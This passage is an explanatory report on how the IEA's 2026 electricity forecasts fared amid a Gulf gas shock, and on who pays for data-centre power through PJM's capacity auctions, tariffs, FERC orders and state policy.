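| Electricity demand | +3.6% | +3.6% | +3.8% |
| Renewable generation | +8.4% | more than +8% | further growth, to 37% of all generation |
| Solar generation | just over +600 TWh | about +600 TWh | similar to 2026 |
| Gas-fired generation | +2.6% | flat | growth resumes |
| Coal-fired generation | −0.9% | up | down |
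| Nuclear generation | +2.8% | up, by less than in 2025 | more than +4% |
| CO2 from power plants | −0.4% | +1% | flat |

The comparison is imperfect because the February column contains five-year averages, which the agency never expected every year to match. Many new reactors, for example, are due to open late in the period. Still, flat gas output is unusual, and 2026 would be only the third year in ten without significant growth.

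Coal-fired output is probably rising by between 1% and 2%, instead of falling by almost 1%. The July text gives no percentage for coal, so this estimate is based on the other figures. Demand growth of 3.6% requires about 1,100 TWh more generation, including losses. Renewables and nuclear power add around 900 TWh and gas adds nothing, which leaves up to 200 TWh for coal and oil. The emissions forecast points to a slightly smaller increase.

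Expensive gas accounts for about half of the change in emissions. The difference between a 0.4% fall and a 1% rise is about 190 million tonnes of CO2. In the February forecast, gas-fired output grew by an average of 185 TWh a year. If coal plants generate that electricity instead, they emit about 90 million tonnes more. Nuclear delays and maintenance could explain another 50 million tonnes, if coal filled that gap too. The IEA also blames weather, which increased coal- and oil-fired generation in the first half of the year.

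### Why the 2025 baseline moved

The July update raised the estimate of world electricity demand in 2025 from 28,200 to 28,600 TWh without explaining why. Faster growth that year is not the cause, because the IEA's growth estimate stayed at about 3% throughout, including in the spring review that Bocca (2026) summarised for the World Economic Forum.

The most likely reasons are more complete national statistics for past years and a change in what the agency counts as demand. Some growth rates also changed slightly. India's for 2025, for example, rose from 1.4% to 1.6%, which adds only about 3 TWh.

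Applying February's growth rate to July's revised baseline gives consumption of about 34,100 TWh in 2030, compared with the published 33,600 TWh. The difference is about as much electricity as all the world's data centres used in 2025. If consumption does reach 34,100 TWh, the forecast growth rate will have been right even though the published total was too low.

### Who used less electricity

Pakistan and Bangladesh had to cut back on energy use because they rely on imported LNG, and their utilities and customers can't afford to outbid buyers in Japan or Germany. The IEA says their governments ordered fuel-saving measures that reduced electricity use, but it does not say by how much.

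The two countries together use less than 1% of the world's electricity, so even a 10% cut in both would lower world demand by less than 0.1%. The world growth rate therefore barely reflects how badly the shock hurt them.

The IEA expects electricity demand in 2026 to grow by 5.5% in China, where factories are busier and drivers are charging more electric cars, and by 7% in India. On these figures, the two countries account for over 60% of world growth. Both generate only a few per cent of their electricity from gas, which largely explains why the loss of so much LNG hardly affected world demand.

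In the EU, demand is growing despite the higher prices. Many households and companies have fixed-price contracts, so a jump in the wholesale price takes months to reach them. Some of the damage from high prices may therefore appear only in 2027, particularly in industry.

### El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and changes weather around the world. In July the IEA warned that a stronger El Niño than expected in 2026 was a risk to its forecast, because it could raise electricity demand for cooling in many regions.

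El Niño also tends to reduce renewable power by lowering river flows and weakening winds in parts of Latin America and Southeast Asia, so countries there burn more coal and gas to avoid shortages. The world's hydropower plants generate roughly 4,500 TWh a year. If drought cut that by 2% and coal plants made up the difference, they would emit about 85 million tonnes more CO2, raising the power sector's emissions by 0.6%.

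El Niño often weakens India's monsoon, which would reverse the effect of the early rains in 2025. It usually peaks around the end of the year, so much of its effect would come in 2027, the year for which the IEA forecasts flat emissions. Countries that had to replace lost hydropower while LNG was still scarce would probably turn to coal first.

### The November *World Energy Outlook*

The agency published its *World Energy Outlook 2026* on 19 November. Its executive director, Fatih Birol, told Reuters that the energy world would "never be the same again". But the main scenarios changed little from the previous year's, as Evans points out. They depend mostly on government policy, and few governments had yet turned their response to the crisis into law.

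Electricity's share of the energy consumers use approaches 30% by 2035 in every scenario that explores where policies could lead, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026). Reuters puts the current share at about 23%. *Electricity 2026* gave 21% for 2025 and 24% for 2030, so the two publications evidently measure the share differently, but in both it rises by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points a year.

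Electricity's share could rise faster. *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035* (Das, 2026) describes an IEA special report that found countries could reach that share with technologies that already make economic sense. Governments at the COP31 climate talks in November failed to adopt the figure as a goal.

Industrial Info Resources reports that electricity use nearly doubles by 2050 in the *Outlook*. If demand grew at the rate in the February forecast until 2030, even a full doubling from the 2025 level would require growth of only about 2.6% a year after that. The late 2020s would then be a period of unusually fast growth.

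Cooling is another large source of demand. The *Outlook* finds that, for the first time, buildings need more energy for cooling than for heating, and that cooling will provide 40% of the growth in "useful energy" over the next decade. Useful energy is what equipment delivers, such as cool air or motion, rather than the fuel or electricity it uses. An air conditioner can remove three units of heat with one unit of electricity, so cooling's share of the growth in electricity use will be much smaller than 40%.

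Solar leads strong growth in renewables in every scenario. The agency raised its outlook for nuclear power because of the crisis, according to World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026). Reactors take many years to build, so this should make little difference before 2030.

Evans also reports that the world's total CO2 emissions may have peaked in 2025. Although power plants are emitting more in 2026, a fall in emissions from oil could outweigh that rise. The Gulf's lost oil deliveries had reached 2.8 billion barrels by mid-November, and burning that much oil would emit over a billion tonnes of CO2. Even if emergency stocks and other producers replaced three quarters of the lost oil, the remaining fall in emissions would be about twice the forecast rise from the power sector.

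### How the length of the shock changes the outlook

The shock's duration will determine the scale of the change, according to the IEA's *As an unprecedented shock reshapes the energy world* (2026), the press release for the *Outlook*. Euronews' *Iran conflict sparks historic energy security threat, IEA warns* (2026) adds that a longer crisis would make it harder for energy markets to recover.

The agency's analysts also modelled a long crisis. In this Additional Response Case, shipping through the strait remains risky and governments speed up electrification and efficiency. World oil demand in 2035 is 97 million barrels a day, 4.4 million lower than in the Stated Policies Scenario. The world's need for oil from the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day before the war to 8.5 million in 2030 and less than 2 million in 2035.

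A long crisis would therefore probably raise electricity demand, although high prices reduce it at first. If electric vehicles replaced all 4.4 million barrels of oil a day, they would use very roughly 800 TWh a year, or about 2% of the world's electricity by then. Vehicles would actually use less, because some of the oil savings come from efficiency and other fuels, but heat pumps that replace gas boilers would also add to electricity demand.

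Gas demand would fall by more, to over 300 billion cubic metres below its level under stated policies. That difference is five times the amount of gas lost by mid-November. In the February forecast, gas plants generate 926 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, which would take around 185 billion cubic metres of extra gas a year. Importing countries are unlikely to build plants that need this gas if they doubt it will arrive.

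The *Outlook* finds that electric technologies can now compete on cost across large parts of transport, heating and industry, but that countries may lack the grids, charging stations and power supplies to use them, which could slow the change. Concern about energy security can also favour coal as well as clean power, and India and China have plenty of coal. When the IEA published its investment report in May, Birol said that countries were turning to domestic resources ranging from renewables and nuclear to coal.

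### What has held and what has failed by December 2026

Full-year statistics for 2026 will not be available until 2027, so any assessment of the February forecast still relies largely on the July update. Demand in the world as a whole, the United States and India is growing at the pace the agency forecast in February. Growth of about 3.5% a year from July's figure for 2027 would be enough to match the February growth path to 2030.

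Renewables are also close to their forecast path. The agency still expects them to overtake coal in 2026 and solar to overtake wind. In November it forecast almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity through 2031, according to Headwaters Wire.

The forecast has failed so far on gas, coal and emissions, and nuclear power is behind. Nobody could have been expected to predict the war, but without a range around the 2030 figures, readers could not see how much the fuel mix depended on cheap gas. The missed year also makes the 2030 figures harder to reach:

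| | Average growth forecast in February | Growth now needed each year, 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 8.4% | about 8.5% |
| Gas | 2.6% | about 3.2% |
| Nuclear | 2.8% | about 3.3% |
| Coal | −0.9% | about −1.5% |

Nuclear power could recover most easily, since delayed reactors are due to open in 2027. A recovery in gas is more doubtful. The July update forecasts that gas-fired output will grow again in 2027, but it described the loss of LNG as temporary, and the crisis was still going on in December. If LNG stays scarce, coal plants in Asia will probably keep running more than the February forecast assumed, unless solar output grows by more than about 600 TWh a year.

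## Who pays for data-centre power in the United States

The gas shock hardly moved US wholesale electricity prices in the spring of 2026, but households on the PJM grid were already paying much more to keep power plants available at peak times. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of that cost to data centres. Nationally, however, electricity prices had until recently tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster.

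### How a data centre can raise or lower other bills

A large part of an electricity bill pays for equipment whose cost hardly depends on how much power people use. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on power plants and wires and sells 10 TWh, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover that cost. A data centre then adds 2 TWh of sales. If the utility has enough spare capacity, it can spread the same $1 billion over 12 TWh, and the charge falls to 8.3 cents.

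If the utility has to build new equipment, the effect on existing customers depends on the cost. At an extra $100 million a year, they pay 9.2 cents and still gain. At $200 million their charge doesn't change, and at $300 million it rises to 10.8 cents. They also gain less if the data centre negotiates a discount.

The utility usually recovers its investment over several decades. If the data centre closes after ten years, or never uses most of the power it requested, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment that nobody needs.

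Data centres can also raise fuel and wholesale power prices. In a 100 GW market, a data centre that raises the price by just 50 cents per megawatt-hour costs other customers $50,000 an hour. Power plants that burn more gas to supply data centres may also raise the price of heating. The federal orders that keep old coal plants open can add costs, whether or not data centres are nearby.

### PJM's capacity auctions

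The most direct effect on bills comes through PJM's capacity market, an auction for commitments from power plants to be available at peak times. Plants are paid for this separately from the energy they sell. PJM forecasts peak load for a year that starts in June, adds a reserve, and accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity. It pays every accepted plant the same price. Electricity suppliers then pay for capacity based on their customers' share of peak load and pass on the cost.

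PJM sets the price in dollars per megawatt per day. A household that draws 2 kilowatts at the peak needs 0.002 megawatts, so its yearly cost is:

price × 0.002 × 365 = price × 0.73

The prices in the table come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator.

| Year, June to May | Price per megawatt-day | Yearly cost for 2 kW of peak demand |
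|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $21 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $197 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $240 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $243 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $237 |

The household's monthly cost therefore rose from less than $2 to about $16, and then to $20. Actual bills differ because PJM adjusts each supplier's share for reserves and many suppliers buy power years ahead. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose 17–20% in 2025, and Lahvis and colleagues attribute part of the increase to capacity prices.

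However, the starting price was unusually low. In the auction for 2021/22, the price was $140, or about $102 a year for the same household. The cost in 2026/27 is a little more than double that.

A small increase in demand can have a large effect on the price. Suppose owners of 130 GW of power plants would accept $100 per megawatt-day, but the next 2 GW cost $300. Buying 130 GW costs $13 million a day, while buying 132 GW costs almost $40 million, because PJM pays every plant the higher price. The monitor found something similar when it recalculated three real auctions without the large loads that utilities had added to their forecasts:

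| Year | Increase in total cost from large loads | Increase in capacity bought |
|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | 174% | 1.7% |
| 2026/27 | 82% | 0.7% |
| 2027/28 | 66% | 1.0% |

The percentages fall partly because a price cap has applied since the second of these auctions. After Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to FERC, a settlement limited the price to about $325 and set a floor of about $175. Without the cap, the price for 2027/28 would have been $529.80, according to PJM figures quoted by the electricity supplier Calpine Energy Solutions (2025). At that price, the example household would have paid $387 a year instead of $243.

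In April 2026, FERC extended the cap to two more auctions. Shapiro's office puts the savings from all four auctions at about $45 billion. The cap's opponents argue that it hides the shortage and discourages investors from building power plants. PJM's estimates give them some support, because a new gas turbine would need $663 per megawatt-day in its first year, although it could earn part of that by selling energy.

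But higher prices have so far brought in little new capacity. Developers face slow permits and long waits for turbines, and an auction that guarantees a price for only one year does little to help them finance a plant. Most of the extra money would also go to existing plants. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that only 7% of the $163 billion in capacity payments it expected through 2033 would support new supply. Some of the rest might still be useful if it kept old plants open.

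### The July 2026 auction and the data-centre share

The latest auction, in July 2026, covers the year from June 2028. The price reached the cap again, and PJM bought 138,318 megawatts for $16.4 billion, according to PJM (2026). New plants and upgrades provided only 525 megawatts, less than half a per cent of the capacity bought. Even with the capacity that some utilities provide for themselves, the region was 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target.

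PJM stresses that a shortfall does not mean there will be power cuts. The region would still have a reserve of 14.7% above its expected peak, but that is well below the target of about 20%. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research thinks the market is failing to attract new plants or cuts in demand, and warns of "an intervention doom loop", Howland (2026) reports in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

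The monitor attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres (Howland 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). BTW Media reports that data centres accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total over the last four auctions, or 46%. Spread evenly over PJM's 67 million residents, that $29.4 billion would average about $110 per person a year, but businesses, including the data centres themselves, pay much of it.

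The total also overstates what customers pay. PJM points out that suppliers do not pay the auction price for the needs they meet with their own power plants or long-term contracts.

A share of this kind is hard to interpret because several causes can each account for the same price increase. If a region with just enough capacity loses 2 GW of old plants and gains 2 GW of data centres, it will be 4 GW short. Removing the data centres from the calculation might lower the price by several billion dollars, but so might keeping the old plants. The two savings could add up to more than the entire increase.

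This is one reason why critics can blame PJM, rather than data centres, for the increase in customers' costs. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, estimate that errors in PJM's reliability model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the AI and data-centre industries, so some of its customers would benefit if regulators blamed PJM. Even if the authors are right about the errors, data centres could still have caused much of the increase. PJM expects its peak load to grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about 30 GW of that growth.

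Customers are also paying for power capacity for data centres that haven't been built yet. These sites accounted for about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centres in the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. The auction buys capacity in advance because power plants take years to build. But if some of the data centres are never built, households will have paid for capacity that the region did not need.

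### Why growing demand has often lowered prices

However, a 2025 study by researchers at the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, inflation-adjusted retail electricity prices tended to fall in the US states where demand grew fastest and generally rose in states where demand shrank. The researchers attributed this to utilities spreading their fixed costs over more sales when demand grows. They warned that the pattern might not continue if demand grew faster than utilities could add supply.

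The study is consistent with the monitor's estimate. It covers years in which many utilities still had spare capacity, and it ends before June 2025, when customers began to pay PJM's higher price. It also covers the whole country, including states where regulated utilities own their power plants and recover what they spent on them. A shortage in those states does not automatically raise the price paid to every existing plant.

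Average prices can also hide what happens to households. Suppose existing customers buy 10 TWh at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a data centre adds 2 TWh at 8 cents. The average price falls to 13.8 cents, but existing customers still pay 15 cents. Large users usually pay lower rates, partly because they need less local wiring for each unit of electricity.

The IEA's Spencer and Singh similarly conclude that the effect on prices depends on local conditions and policy. A data centre that uses spare capacity in a state with well-designed tariffs may lower everyone's bills, but the same data centre could raise them in PJM. The evidence for higher bills is strongest there because PJM is short of capacity and pays all plants the same price.

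### Tariffs and company pledges

Many states now use special tariffs for large loads to protect other customers. In November 2025, Virginia's utility regulator approved one for Dominion Energy, which serves the world's largest cluster of data centres. From 2027, new customers that need 25 megawatts or more must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity, whether they use it or not.

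A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but draws only 30 would therefore pay for 85 megawatts of wires and 60 megawatts of generation. This makes exaggerated requests expensive. After Ohio adopted a similar tariff in 2025, data-centre requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13 gigawatts.

The protection is incomplete. If Dominion recovers the cost of a power line evenly over 40 years, customers will have paid only 35% of it by the end of a 14-year contract. Other customers could have to pay the rest if no other company takes over the site. The tariff also covers only Dominion's own charges, so it does not stop a data centre in Virginia from raising PJM's capacity price for a household in New Jersey.

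Technology companies have promised to cover the costs of powering their data centres. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In March several large companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to supply or buy new generation for their sites and pay for the grid upgrades those sites need.

The value of such a promise depends on how a company counts its costs. At the July price, a data centre that needs 1 GW of capacity pays about $119 million a year for it. If its demand also raises the price of PJM's other 137 GW by $10 per megawatt-day, other customers pay an extra $500 million a year, so the company could pay its own bill in full and still leave them worse off. A company that brings new generation avoids most of this effect, but only if the plant opens by the time the data centre needs it.

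### The federal rulemaking and its outcome

On 23 October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed FERC to consider national rules for connecting large loads to the grid. His proposal covered customers with loads above 20 megawatts, who would pay for all the grid upgrades they required. States have traditionally controlled how electricity customers connect to the grid, so the proposal would have given the federal government a new role.

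On 18 June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, rather than adopting a national rule. FERC's announcement lists five subjects, including faster studies, flexible loads, data centres that share a site with a power plant, and the prevention of cost shifting. The orders did not change any tariff, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. The law firm White & Case reports that FERC also kept the original rulemaking open for regions without a regional grid operator.

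Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, write that the regulators' decision stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. It gave companies less certainty than a single rule would have, but regions differ enough that a single rule might have worked badly in some of them.

The orders also leave the most contentious part of household bills to the states. In its fact sheet, FERC says it guards against cost shifting between users of the transmission system, while states are responsible for preventing it between retail customers. If data centres cause $100 million of grid costs in one utility's area, FERC can make that utility pay, but the state decides how to split the bill between data centres and households.

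The grid operators filed their proposals in November. PJM wants to study new large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, and other operators proposed rules on flexibility, new capacity and cost transparency (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

### PJM's attempts to assign the cost

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of all 13 PJM states, from both parties, asked PJM for an emergency auction. They wanted it to offer contracts of up to 15 years to new power plants. Suppliers of data centres that had neither secured new capacity nor agreed to power cuts would bear the cost.

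PJM planned to buy about 6,800 megawatts, the shortfall from the July auction. At $663 per megawatt-day, PJM's estimate of the first-year revenue a gas turbine needs, that capacity would cost about $1.6 billion a year before deducting any income from energy sales. Long contracts make plants easier to finance, but they also move risk from investors to customers, because someone would have to keep paying for the plants if AI companies built fewer data centres than expected.

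It was still unclear who would pay. Under the July plan, PJM would charge each area according to its forecast growth in peak load, and the states would pass the cost on to large loads. If a state had no system for this, its ordinary customers might pay too. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* that PJM itself thought the plan's success depended on the states protecting those customers.

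FERC accepted the plan on 29 September but suspended it for five months, partly because of questions about how PJM would divide the cost, according to the Troutman Energy Report. PJM filed a revised version a month later and now hopes to start buying on 1 March 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

By then PJM may need far less capacity. Utilities have lowered their forecasts for large loads, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies think the purchase could shrink to 630 megawatts, as Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If the analysts are right, more than 90% of the shortfall disappeared within four months without any new power plants. Customers will still pay the July price for the capacity PJM has already bought.

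Forecasts can also be too low. In the summer of 2025, large loads around Chicago and in Dominion's territory drew 14% and 12% more than utilities had forecast, while in three other areas the expected loads did not appear at all.

PJM also proposed to cut power first to new large loads that had not brought matching generation, and to stop buying capacity for many of them. FERC rejected most of this plan in October, finding that the proposed cuts intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

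### What each side wants

Consumer advocates want to keep uncertain data centres out of the auctions. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* that in November several state advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They argued that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily. The monitor wants PJM to buy capacity separately for new data centres that do not bring their own generation.

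In June, before it changed its position, PJM made the best argument against removing data centres from the auction. They would still get power at nearly all times, since shortages are rare, but would not help pay for the plants that supply it. The lower auction price would also give investors less reason to build plants. The advocates' proposal therefore works only if data centres accept power cuts or pay for new capacity in another way.

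Developers argue that data centres are customers like any other and should not lose power first just because they are new. An old steel mill adds as much to peak demand as a new data centre of the same size. Consumer advocates can reply that the steel mill did not cause the present shortage, but both would have to cut their demand to end it. Developers also say that large new sales help pay for the grid, and the Berkeley and Brattle study supports this for places with spare capacity.

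Utilities earn returns on new equipment, so they have a reason to welcome large demand forecasts, but they don't want to pay for that equipment if a customer leaves. In PJM's consultations, they joined the data-centre industry in proposing that suppliers decide how much emergency capacity to buy for their new large customers. This was the only proposal to win the required two-thirds majority among PJM's members, but PJM's board chose a more centralised plan.

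### State laws, moratoria and the midterms

States protect other customers to different degrees. Oregon passed a law in 2025 that puts very large electricity users in a separate class, so regulators can charge them for the costs they cause. A 2026 New Jersey law lets data centres offset their demand by paying other customers to use less at busy times, which could be quicker than building a power plant.

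Texas had planned stricter connection rules but softened them in September 2026. Its regulator dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers more time to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). These changes should help serious projects that are running late, but they also make it cheaper to keep doubtful projects in the queue.

Some communities have stopped new projects, at least temporarily. St. Charles, a city near St. Louis, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a proposed data centre. Legislators in several states, including New York and Georgia, proposed statewide pauses in early 2026.

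A moratorium can give a town time to write rules on noise, water and land use, but it does little to hold down electricity bills if the developer moves to the next county. In PJM, the town's residents would still pay the higher capacity price unless the company built the data centre outside PJM or not at all.

Both parties are divided on data centres. President Trump wants to connect them quickly and says households should not pay for them. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, has supported local governments that want to block them. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium, while many Democratic governors want the investment but want data centres to pay more.

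The parties disagree more clearly about why electricity is expensive. Republicans tend to blame state climate policies and the closure of coal and gas plants, while Democrats blame data centres and the administration's policies against wind and solar power. In PJM, both explanations are partly right, because more supply from any dependable source would have reduced the shortage.

Power bills had already been an issue in the elections of November 2025. Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat, became governor of New Jersey after promising to declare a state of emergency over utility costs, and Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility commission. In 2026 Shapiro, who was running for re-election in Pennsylvania, publicised the billions of dollars that the extended price cap would save.

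Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026, but the result does not show how many votes electricity bills changed. Voters were also worried about other prices, and the largest jump in PJM's capacity cost had reached customers 17 months earlier. Congress has little direct control over electricity bills. FERC and the states decide most of the rules, and until those rules change, households will keep paying through PJM's auctions for capacity to serve data centres that may never open.
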